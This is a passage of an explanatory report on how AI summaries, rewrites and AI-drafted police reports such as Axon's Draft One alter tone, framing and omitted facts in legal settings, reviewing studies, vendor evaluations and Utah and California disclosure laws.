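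This could still happen, though, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, and most of the state court staff and judges who use AI rely on public chatbots. A judge who has spent a week on sentencing memos from prosecutors might get a different summary of the next file than a colleague who has not. Two members of an appeal panel could then read different accounts of the same case, each assuming the other had read the same one. Writing every summary for a judge is not a safe default either, given the missing criticism of officials.

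A matched-pair test could measure this by giving a system the same file after two different conversation histories. The stakes are higher when AI agents pass work to one another, because a fact missing from the first summary will also be missing from the research and draft ruling built on it. Cho and colleagues recommend checking for omissions before each handover and not carrying an assumed role from one task to the next without saying so.

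### Framing changes in reviews and news

Models also change the overall impression of a text when nobody gives them a role. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. For reviews, the two labels differed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and 34.5% for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For interviews, they differed in 22% to 26% of cases.

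In one example, GPT-4o-mini labelled a customer's review of a tablet as neutral. The customer calls the tablet "fun" and "useful" for its price and likes its home screens, wallpaper and apps. The customer then complains about the storage, the manual and a connection that fails "from time to time", but says the tablet is fast, light and still enjoyable most of the time. The review ends with more complaints and a decision to return the tablet.

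GPT-3.5-turbo's summary reduces the praise to half a sentence about customisation and apps. It then lists the complaints about the storage, the unreliable extra storage, the connection and the battery, and ends with the return. The label changed to negative. Nearly everything in the summary is in the review, but it omits the speed, the weight and the customer's continuing enjoyment. It also omits "from time to time", which turns an occasional fault into a general one. In a court file, the same kind of cut could turn "he sometimes shouted" into "he shouted". The summary is still defensible, because the customer did return the tablet.

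In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In interviews it was from negative to neutral, though the models also made 7% to 9% of the interviews more negative. Much of the change was therefore towards blander text, which would be a success by the flat-tone standard and an error by the standard of tone fidelity. Some of the changes may be mistakes by the model that assigned the labels.

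The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), added newer models and found a higher average rate of 26.4%. It also had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals (Cohen's h of about 0.7).

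That is a large effect, but the researchers chose extreme examples for this test, such as summaries that turned negative reviews positive. In the first version of the study, complete reversals in either direction occurred in only 1.6% to 4% of review summaries. The result shows that a badly distorted summary can change a choice, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an ordinary one.

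Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared models with human writers. Their benchmark, FIFO, covers 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC news articles. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning it pushed one interpretation of the event through its emphasis, omissions or wording. For one article, the human writer reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while the AI summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

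An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of the AI summaries, and the researchers used these labels to correct for the voting models' mistakes. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed. The corrected rate is therefore:

framing rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

If the voting models label 60% of a system's summaries as framed, its corrected rate is 53%. The human rate was also 53% for summaries of political news, but 31% for health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded the human rates. The comparison assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes on human and AI writing, which the researchers did not check.

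Systems given extra training on the human-written BBC summaries had rates roughly 8 to 19 points lower than their base versions. A court might get a similar benefit by training a tool on summaries its own staff had written and checked, although the tool would also learn any slant in them.

The models in all these studies are far behind those on sale in late 2026. Newer models may well follow a source more closely, but they still have to leave things out when they summarize.

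### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Alessa and colleagues tried this in the first version of their study, with a prompt that told the model to be unbiased, cover every part of the text and keep its sentiment. They also measured how often a summary resembled the opening third of its source noticeably more than the middle third. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on product reviews.

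| Method | Framing changed | Opening over-emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Prompt asking for an unbiased summary | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Equal space for each third of the text | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Making negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |

The instruction made almost no difference to framing (on interviews, the rate fell from 21.9% to 21.0%) and made the emphasis on the opening much worse. Forcing equal coverage brought in more of the source overall but doubled the emphasis on the opening, which would matter in a court file that begins with the prosecution's account. Making negative words less likely reduced framing changes only slightly, and in a criminal case it could leave the harm done to the victim out of the summary.

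A more direct remedy is a fixed list of facts that every summary must include. Software could check a draft against the list, much as Cho and colleagues checked theirs. This should work well for routine matters such as debt claims, where the law determines most of what a judge needs to know. In sentencing or asylum cases, someone has to write the list for each file, and that person then chooses the facts. A list for the Swiss case would surely have included the dates and the gazette, but perhaps not the man's visit to the municipal office, which even the legal experts left out.

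Courts could also ask for a summary from each side's point of view. Cho and colleagues suggest showing readers what the versions for different roles omit. In the Swiss case, a judge who read both the defence and prosecution versions would have seen the court's criticism of officials. But neither defence summary says that the man lost, and Llama's treats an excuse as valid even though the court had rejected it. o1 also wrote over 50% more for the defence than for the prosecution. In a pending case, the parties' briefs already present each side, and their lawyers are accountable for what they say.

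A further objection comes from Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, who fear in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that a judge who asks a chatbot for the best arguments on both sides may become anchored to its answers, especially in hard cases, where the judge has least to check them against. The worry is reasonable, but they don't test it with an experiment.

They prefer interfaces that leave the whole document on the screen. One of their tools keeps the grammatical core of each sentence dark and fades the rest to lighter greys, so readers can skim the dark text and still see the rest. If the software can't determine what matters in a passage, it leaves the passage in ordinary black. In some experiments with fading or highlighting, people finished reading tasks up to 30% faster, and some also understood more.

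Fading the words outside a sentence's grammatical core is still a form of selection, although the reader can reverse it at a glance. Those words may include "by his account" or "from time to time", and a hurried judge could skip the words that keep a statement fair. Fading also saves much less time than a summary. The criminal decisions in Cho and colleagues' sample averaged 2,940 words, so reading one 30% faster takes about as long as reading 2,060 words at normal speed, while o1's summaries for a judge averaged 380 words.

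Another of their tools puts many AI answers side by side and marks where they agree or differ. They tried an earlier version on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question that Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had asked chatbots in an insurance case. All ten of GPT-4's answers said or leaned towards yes, and all ten of Gemini 1.5's leaned towards no, so a judge who asked only one of them would not have seen the disagreement.

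With summaries, this display would show a fact that appears in three versions out of ten, but not one that every version omits, like the visit to the municipal office. Nielsen and colleagues warn that agreement between answers does not make them correct. Finding a fact that every version omits requires comparing the summaries with the source. An interface could list everything in the file that the summary leaves out, but for most files that list would be much longer than the summary, and someone would have to decide what to put first.

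## What happens to emotional language when AI rewrites a text

A summary has to drop most of its source, so some loss of feeling is hard to avoid. But an officer who asks a chatbot to tidy a statement, or a judge who asks one to rephrase a paragraph, as some court guidelines now allow, expects the same content at about the same length. If the rewrite changes the emotional tone, the model's choice of words is the likely cause.

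Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured how AI revision changed the emotional language in 86 essays. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as newspaper opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. Each student then revised their draft using feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so they could compare each model's revisions with the students' own.

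### More emotional words, both positive and negative

The researchers measured tone with an emotion lexicon that covers eight emotions, including fear and trust, as well as positive and negative words in general. The table shows how the density of these words changed from the first draft when the prompt asked for a general revision.

| Type of word | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
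| Positive | Typically under 5% either way | 37% to 54% more |
| Trust | Typically under 5% either way | 17% to 53% more |
| Negative | Typically under 5% either way | 24% to 38% more |

If a draft had 5 positive words in every 100, the models' versions would have about 7 or 8. Abdulhai and colleagues call the increase a rough doubling in one place and "slightly more words" of positivity and trust in another, but their figures fall between the two.

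The comparison is a little unfair because the students were revising their own work. Authors tend to keep their own words, and a person editing someone else's essay might have changed more. In a legal setting, a clerk or colleague would often be the fairer comparison.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward prose that most readers find convincing. That could explain why the revisions also used more formal and analytical vocabulary. The experiment did not test this explanation.

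### The "minimal" prompt asked for a rewrite

The project page for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* calls it surprising that emotional language rose even when the prompt asked for minimal changes. The prompt's wording makes this less surprising. The table lists three of the instructions and the shift in meaning each produced in GPT-5 Mini's revisions when the model had no expert feedback.

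| Researchers' label | Instruction | Shift in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar | 0.051 |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count | 0.240 |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth | 0.361 |

A program measures the shift by turning each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and calculating the distance between the original essay and the rewrite. The "minimal" prompt shifted essays nearly five times as far as the grammar prompt did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it shifted them almost nine times as far (0.347 against 0.039).

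Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary under the "minimal" prompt (an average of 0.57) than under the general one (0.48), on a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies and 1 means no words in common. The students averaged about 0.2 to 0.3. The emotional shift under the "minimal" prompt is therefore evidence about rewriting at the same length, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a user asked a model to change as few words as possible.

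The paper's claim that models alter meaning even when asked to edit only grammar also needs a qualification. The prompts in question included the expert's feedback, which could call for better claims or evidence as well as better wording. Such feedback conflicted with the instruction to edit only grammar. On a second measure of meaning, GPT-5 Mini's grammar edits changed the essays about three times as much with the feedback as without it (0.042 against 0.013).

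A court could reasonably conclude that a narrow instruction with no other guidance is safer than "improve this", but individual edits can still be unsafe when the average shift is small. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit deleted "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite, but kept the conclusion. A reversal like this changes very few words, so it may barely affect a measure of the whole essay's meaning. In a draft ruling, it could change which side a finding supports.

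### Why AI text can also look more neutral

An earlier review, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), seems to point the other way. It surveyed 44 studies and reported that AI text is consistently more neutral in sentiment than human text. That finding rests on three 2023 papers, covering tweets, answers to questions and medical text, which disagree on whether AI text is more or less positive. Over half of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

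The rest of the survey's evidence on emotion is mixed. One study found less fear and anger in AI news articles than in human ones, while another found AI hotel reviews more emotional than human ones. Genre may explain the difference, since open emotion is discouraged in news but welcome in hotel reviews. If models exaggerate the conventions of the genre they write in, an AI-drafted order might be flatter than a judge's, and an AI-drafted closing argument more heated than a lawyer's, though nobody has tested this.

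Results also depend on the task. Much of the research in the survey had models write new text, for instance from a title or a question, and compared it with human writing. Abdulhai and colleagues compared each revised essay with its earlier draft. A revised essay can have more emotional words than its draft and still have proportionally fewer than a typical human tweet.

Their second experiment loosely fits this explanation. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o Mini. Among those who let the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people with no access. So text written largely by the model took a side less often, while revised text had more emotional vocabulary. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, and they may already have had weaker opinions. Taking no side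 is also different from using unemotional language.

Word counts and sentiment scores also measure different things. Suppose a draft has 6 positive and 3 negative words in every 100. If a rewrite increased positive words by 45% and negative words by 31%, both near the middle of the models' ranges, the counts would be 8.7 and 3.9. The text would have 40% more emotional words, but the ratio of positive to negative would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2. A program that labels whole sentences as positive, negative or neutral might give similar results for both versions.

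Emotion classifiers may also misread AI text. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on human writing did poorly on AI writing, and vice versa. A court that bought one to check AI drafts would need to know whether it was trained on human or AI writing. Counting emotional words avoids this problem but doesn't account for context.

### What this means for statements and rulings

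The two bodies of research agree that AI prose is less personal, a change that matters a good deal in law. In the general revisions of the car essays, pronouns fell by 40% to 60%, and the survey reports fewer first-person pronouns in AI text. Because this pattern appears across models and tasks, it is more likely to carry over to legal documents than any particular figure for emotional words.

An AI might rewrite Cole's statement to the police, "I was afraid of him, so I hit him," as "Fear prompted the blow." The rewrite leaves out who was afraid and of whom, and Cole's defence depends on both. A lexicon-based measure could still give the two versions the same score, because each has one word for fear.

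In one of the car essays, GPT-5 Mini similarly changed the student's phrase "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new phrase no longer mentions the woman or suggests that the car was to blame. It is calmer, even though the models' revisions contained more emotional words on average. A batch of rewritten statements could likewise contain more emotional words on average even if some statements had lost the feeling they were supposed to convey.

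AI rewriting may also remove hedges. According to one study in the survey, AI essays contain fewer expressions of how sure the writer is, and others report fewer uses of "might" and "could". In a witness statement, changing "might have seen a knife" to "saw a knife" would alter the meaning.

The figures for emotional words are a weaker guide to legal text. The essays were short pieces of advocacy on one topic, and strengthening the language is a fairly natural way to revise advocacy. A model might treat a police report differently. Terčon and Dobrovoljc do not list legal documents among the genres studied. The three models that revised the essays were also small, fast versions that newer ones have since surpassed.

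Abdulhai and colleagues examined only one kind of professional writing, peer reviews for an AI conference. Reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated gave slightly higher scores than human reviews (4.43 against 4.13), but the researchers did not compare the emotional language of the two groups.

It is also unknown whether models add emotion evenly to both sides of a dispute. In examples from the car essays, the revisions tended to shift in favor of the technology, whatever the student had argued. If a model similarly favored one side in disputes between landlords and tenants, its rewrites would fail the test of even treatment.

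### Will judges' writing become more rhetorical?

Richard Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia, predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) that AI will often make judicial opinions "zestier, more diverse, and less deliberative". The essay presents this as informed speculation, meant partly to clarify how legal writing works now, and assumes that good AI tools become widely available.

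Re argues that persuasive prose takes time and talent, which limits how much of it judges produce. AI reduces the need for both, so judges may use more of it, spending the hours they save on making opinions entertaining instead of checking that the results are right. Re accepts that a shared tool could also make everyone's writing blander. But the same tool can imitate any voice on request, and judges write for audiences, so once some opinions are vivid and readable, other judges will have to match them.

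Re predicts that AI could tone down the emotion in judicial opinions as well as heighten it. A self-absorbed judge could ask AI for "manufactured empathy", and an angry one could have it make every opinion calm and courteous. Re thinks the angry judge might do some good this way, despite the insincerity. The tone of an opinion would then be a poor guide to the judge's feelings, and readers might stop believing sincere expressions of sympathy because false ones would be so easy to produce.

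The evidence so far partly supports this. When GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran thought some readers might find its decisions "wooden or unimaginative". That counts against AI opinions being lively by default. It doesn't directly test Re's argument, which is about judges who ask for a style, because Posner and Saran were testing GPT-4o's decisions.

Re's view that models will master rhetoric before legal reasoning has better support. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which models drafted judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised the drafts' style and language, and found GPT-4.1's almost indistinguishable from professional work. Yet every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. These models are now old, and later ones may do better on the law. The style the committee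 praised was also formal and correct rather than zesty. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that experiments meant to show AI's promise in legal interpretation have instead shown that persuasive, law-like rhetoric can be produced without legal reasoning.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews in a grievous bodily harm case. The officer asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, the English form of a victim impact statement, and for the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge the four-year sentence, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. This is a single anecdote about a police officer, so it supports Re's mechanism more than the forecast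 about judges. It also shows that a model's default tone is only part of the problem, because users can ask for a different one.

No published study appears to have compared the tone of AI-drafted briefs, orders or judgments with that of human ones. Researchers have mostly measured how much AI text there is. *Pro Se Automation* found that, in a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026, the share flagged as AI-generated rose from almost nothing to more than 18%. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal attempts to detect AI text in federal court opinions. Very few federal judges report using AI to draft the documents they file, so there may have been too few AI-drafted opinions to study.

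Researchers could now compare the emotional language of complaints flagged as AI-written with that of unflagged ones, but people who use AI may have different cases or be angrier to start with. A matched-pair test would avoid this problem. Researchers would have current models rewrite complaints written before 2022, then check each rewrite against its original for added emotion, lost hedges and people left out.

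Such a test would not capture one of Re's more interesting concerns, which is how AI drafting affects judges themselves. Judges who repeatedly hold back sarcasm and write courteous opinions may gradually become more respectful, while leaving that work to software would let them publish equally courteous opinions without changing. Re offers no evidence for this effect, but if it exists, an AI tool could keep every ruling even in tone without improving the judge's temper in the courtroom.

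## AI-drafted police reports

Studies of police reports provide some of the evidence that is missing for briefs and rulings. At least two have compared AI-assisted reports with ordinary ones, and in one of them reviewers rated neutrality. Both tested Draft One, which Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras, launched in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that, among early users, Oklahoma City allowed it only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette, Indiana, let officers use it in any case. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI for reports.

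### From audio to narrative

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads and software transcribes it. The officer can start a draft five minutes later.
2. The officer chooses the recordings to use, then enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge, whether there was an arrest, and a length of between 200 and 800 words.
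3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. A language model turns all this into a narrative, with bracketed "[INSERT]" gaps where the audio did not provide the information.
5. The officer fills the gaps and edits the text.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection, then copies the text into the department's records system or submits it through Axon's.

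Tone can enter a report at nearly every step. The transcript contains the anger and fear that people express in words, but also the officer's commentary, because Axon advises officers to describe their observations aloud. If an officer says "he's getting aggressive" on camera, that judgment becomes part of the source, and a draft that repeats it would pass a test of whether its tone matches the source. The transcript also omits anything unspoken, so a victim who shakes and says little may seem calmer in the draft than in person unless the officer adds the detail.

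The officer enters the charge severity before the model writes anything, and ASIS International reports that the model uses the officer's selections. A model that receives "felony" and "arrest" might write a more incriminating account of the same audio than one that receives "minor offence". A matched-pair test could check this by changing only the severity setting, but nobody seems to have published one.

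The vendor's instructions to the model also affect the text. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams objects that neither the police department nor the officer can see these instructions. They may or may not tell the model to avoid loaded words.

The effects can be subtle, as in a sample draft that Axon published in 2024. In a friendly tone, it describes a driver who got a warning for speeding in a school zone and "expressed appreciation" for it. But the draft leaves a gap for the officer to fill in "any anomalies" in the driver's licence, though nothing in it suggests there were any, and another for a justification for not issuing a citation. Both may be reasonable to include, but they prompt the officer to add grounds for suspicion and to defend leniency.

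### How a report shapes the case

Prosecutors usually read the police report early and use it to decide whether to bring charges, and which ones. Judges may rely on it when they decide whether the police had probable cause (adequate grounds) for an arrest and whether to hold the defendant before trial. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the report matters most in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation and the report may be the only official account of what happened.

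The police report also affects plea bargaining, because both sides use it to estimate how a trial would go. It can influence the sentence too. At trial, officers typically rely on their reports to remember an incident from months or years earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

If the report on the fight outside the bar reads "Cole punched Reed twice in the face" and omits Cole's statement that he was afraid, a prosecutor has little reason to consider self-defence. If the report includes the statement, the prosecutor may check the footage before charging him. Cole's lawyer can raise the omission later, but by then Cole may have spent time in jail or accepted a plea offer. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association complained in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become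 the default truth".

The usual controls on emotional evidence do little at this stage. Most of the federal rules of evidence, for example, do not apply to bail decisions or sentencing. However, none of the experiments on judges and jurors described so far tested prosecutors or bail decisions, so the effect of a report's tone on either is unknown.

### The vendor's study of neutrality

The neutrality ratings come from a study by Axon, the vendor of Draft One. In *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated 118 narratives from Axon's customers. Officers wrote 59 of them alone and produced the other 59 by editing Draft One's text. Two reviewers scored each narrative from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which kind it was.

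| Average score | Officer alone | Draft One, edited by an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Neutrality meant avoiding tone or language that might suggest prejudice, and objectivity meant leaving out unsupported opinions. The two groups were nearly equal on both. Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant.

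Draft One narratives and officers' own scored equally on neutrality, but about half of the ratings for each (53% and 51%) were below 5, the only score that meant "fully neutral" on Axon's scale. Axon did not assign the software at random, so the officers who used it may already have been better writers. These officers had also edited the drafts, so the scores don't measure how neutral the model's own text was. In its account of the method, Axon does not mention giving reviewers footage or transcripts, which they would have needed to judge whether a report's tone matched its source.

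Axon also counted "very active" words about suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk". Draft One narratives had fewer than officers' narratives (0.76 against 1.9, p = 0.007), which Axon suggests may better protect the presumption of innocence. The figures are hard to interpret because Axon does not explain their unit and gives the officers' sample size as 66, although the study included only 59 of their narratives.

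The larger problem is that aiming for a low count of incriminating words rewards a flat tone even when it makes the report less accurate. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) gives "fled" and "punched" as examples of incriminating words, and contrasts them with "left" and "pushed". If a suspect punched someone, a draft that said "pushed" would score better but be false. The count also covers only words about suspects, so it would miss passive wording that hides an officer's use of force.

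*Examining Quality and Bias* also describes a matched-pair test for racial bias. In the transcripts for 382 sample reports, Axon changed only the word for the suspect's race, either to another race or to a neutral term. It found no statistically significant difference in completeness, consistency with the transcript or the number of incriminating words. This is the right kind of test, but the summary does not give the size of the differences, so readers can't tell how large a bias it could have missed. Changing the race label also leaves everything else in the transcript the same, including the suspect's dialect and the officer's manner. A second test used reports whose transcripts did not mention race and also found no significant difference, though the incidents differed.

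Axon also says it prevents embellishment by "turning off creativity" in the model, which presumably means reducing the randomness in its word choice. That would make drafts more consistent, but a model with no randomness could still choose "fled" over "left" every time.

### The independent study of accuracy

Adams and colleagues used a stronger design for comparing quality. Their 80 reports came from a randomised trial, so chance rather than officers' preferences determined who had the software. Officers had used Draft One to help write 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The reviewers were 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, with an average of about 22 years' experience of approving reports. They made 354 evaluations without knowing which reports involved AI.

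The supervisors could not identify the AI-assisted reports better than chance. They approved about 22% of the reports in each group. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = .038). Adams estimates that AI assistance moved a report from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th in accuracy. The AI-assisted reports were also harder to read, according to computer analysis.

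The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence by itself. Accuracy was one of six measures, and testing six makes it more likely that one result will fall below the usual significance threshold of .05 by chance. The AI-assisted reports did worse on all six. If the measures were independent, all six would point the same way by chance only about 3% of the time, but they were not independent, since a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. Adams also describes the accuracy measure as "perceived accuracy", so it shows how reliable the reports seemed, not how many errors they contained.

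The study did not measure neutrality, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Axon's scores. There is still no independent evidence on whether Draft One's tone is more or less neutral than an officer's. The study does suggest that supervisors would struggle to adjust for the software's tendencies, because they could not tell when an officer had used it. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as expected from software that works only from a transcript, but approved them just as often.

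### Can officers catch a slanted draft?

Axon's main safeguard is the officer's review, but the draft may change what the officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

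The false details impaired the participants' memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage. The published abstract calls these "largely effective", but the same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes only "partial protection".

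The experiment tested false details, not tone. Participants had read about the incident rather than lived through it, so an officer's memory might be harder to change. Every participant's second text was an AI report, so the results don't show that an AI's errors distort memory more than a colleague's would. Still, a loaded word can itself create a false memory. In Loftus and Palmer's experiment, the word "smashed" led some students to remember broken glass that wasn't there.

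Experiments at Carnegie Mellon University suggest that officers miss errors even when they are looking for them. Experienced officers tried to correct reports with planted mistakes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo. They missed many of the mistakes, including some that could matter in court, such as a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife. These officers had no training in editing AI text, and may have taken less care in a research exercise than they would in a real case.

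The same project found an error in an AI tool's account of an assault victim. The tool was told that the victim did not go to a medical facility, but not why, and it wrote that the victim had refused to go. "Refused" carries little emotion, so a count of emotional words would probably miss it, but it makes the victim seem uncooperative or the injury seem minor. An officer who knew only that the victim had not gone could easily overlook the error.

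Departments can set Draft One to insert obvious errors, which officers must remove before they can export the text. An earlier edition of the *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives the example of a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The errors make it harder to submit a report without reading it. But an officer can find such an error by skimming, and may still not question a word such as "refused".

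In the RTI podcast, Adams recommends a different order of work. The officer would first write or dictate an account, the model would tidy it, and the officer would then edit every sentence. This would record the officer's own impressions before the model's wording could influence them, but it would also carry the officer's slant into the draft.

### Built-in suspicion and the officer's own slant

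Ferguson argues more broadly that AI drafting could weaken the legal limits on police power. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone and probable cause to arrest them, and courts check both against the facts in the officer's account. But a language model fills gaps with whatever usually appears in similar text. If the officer had no good reason for a stop, the model may supply the kind of detail that normally justifies one. Ferguson calls the result "generative suspicion".

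Mary Fan's Jotwell review of an earlier version of the article gives more of its argument. Small changes in wording can blur the order of events, which matters because a search may be lawful only if the grounds for it came first. Ferguson also thinks paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests, so making reports easier to write could lead to more unnecessary arrests. That prediction depends on AI drafting saving time, which Adams's original trial of Draft One did not find.

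Fan raises the reply that long before AI, officers copied and pasted standard phrases from one report to the next, changing only the names, dates and a few details. Ferguson accepts that much report-writing was already formulaic. Officers' reports are also slanted, since officers write as participants and often have an arrest to justify. In Axon's study, 12% of the neutrality ratings for officers' own narratives were "poor" or "very poor", compared with 9% for Draft One narratives. A fair test of the software is whether it does better than officers, and those figures give no reason to think it does worse.

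The two kinds of slant may also add to each other. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a model could repeat victim-blaming language from officers' statements or from its training text. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes a warning that generative AI tends to strengthen sentiment in either direction, and so might amplify a slight bias in an incident report. Neither paper measured these effects in police reports, but the second warning fits Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that AI revision added both positive and negative words to student essays.

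Ferguson's concern is strongest where the software differs from a biased officer. A defence lawyer can question an officer about why the report used "fled", and may find the same habit in the officer's other reports. Nobody can cross-examine the model, and the officer may not know why it chose the word. One vendor's instructions could also produce the same slant in thousands of cases. Once someone finds that slant, though, the vendor could correct it with a single change, which is much easier than retraining thousands of officers.

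### Why the first draft matters

To find the source of a slant in a real case, an auditor needs the recording, the AI draft and the final report. Comparing the recording with the draft shows what the model changed, and comparing the draft with the report shows what the officer changed. Suppose a witness says on camera that a man "left", and the final report uses "fled". Without the draft, the auditor can see that the tone changed but not whether the model or the officer changed it.

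Generating the draft again would not settle the question, because the vendor may have updated the model or its instructions, and the model may produce different wording on a second run. A vendor can test the software on sample transcripts, as Axon did, but such tests do not show what happened in a particular case.

In 2025, the digital rights group EFF reported that Draft One did not keep its drafts. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon executive compared this to using a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author while a Draft One report has two. EFF's argument is better because an officer can try to explain their own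 changes but cannot explain the model's.

Some departments could not find their AI-drafted reports. Lafayette's police told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

Axon appears to have since changed course, at least for some customers. Its 2026 guides list an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing features.

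### What state laws require

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI had helped write a report, and California became the second in October 2025, according to an article by Ferguson in the Kiowa County Press. The table compares the Utah Legislature's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with California's SB 524, as published on FindLaw.

| Requirement | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 |
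|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI in the report | Yes | Yes, and name the program |
| Officer confirms having reviewed the report | Yes | Yes, and that the facts are true |
| Keep the first AI draft | No | Yes, for as long as the report |
| Record who used AI and which footage | No | Yes |
| Meet a standard for tone | No | No |

Utah's *S.B. 205*, a January 2026 bill, proposed extending the disclosure and review rules to other kinds of AI, but the relevant passage does not require drafts to be kept. Prosecutors can be stricter than the legislature. EFF quotes a memo in which the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any narrative written with AI assistance. This policy keeps the model's slant out of reports but does not remove the officer's own slant.

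California's SB 524 makes it possible to check a draft's tone, but an auditor might still lack part of the source. According to Axon's May 2026 guide, Draft One does not store the notes an officer types or dictates before the model writes. If "fled" appears in the first draft but not in the recording, it could have come from the model or from those notes. The law requires departments to keep the draft and record which footage went into it, but does not mention typed notes, the severity setting or the vendor's instructions. For a full check, a department would have to keep these as well.

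The law also provides that an AI draft is not an officer's statement. This seems fair to officers, who should not have to answer for words they deleted. But the rule may make it harder for a defence lawyer to use the draft as an earlier, conflicting account by the officer. The lawyer could presumably still ask why the officer changed, for example, "left" to "fled".

California departments that follow the law should by now have many first drafts alongside the final reports. Researchers with access to both, and to the recordings, could measure how often the model makes an account harsher or milder than its source, and how often officers correct those changes.

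## The Arizona sentence set aside over an AI video of the victim

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals set aside a prison sentence in *State v. Horcasitas* because the trial judge had relied on an AI-generated video in which the dead victim appeared to forgive his killer. The court's main objection was that the victim had never said the words, though news coverage has often treated the case as a ruling about emotion.

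### A script, a face and a voice

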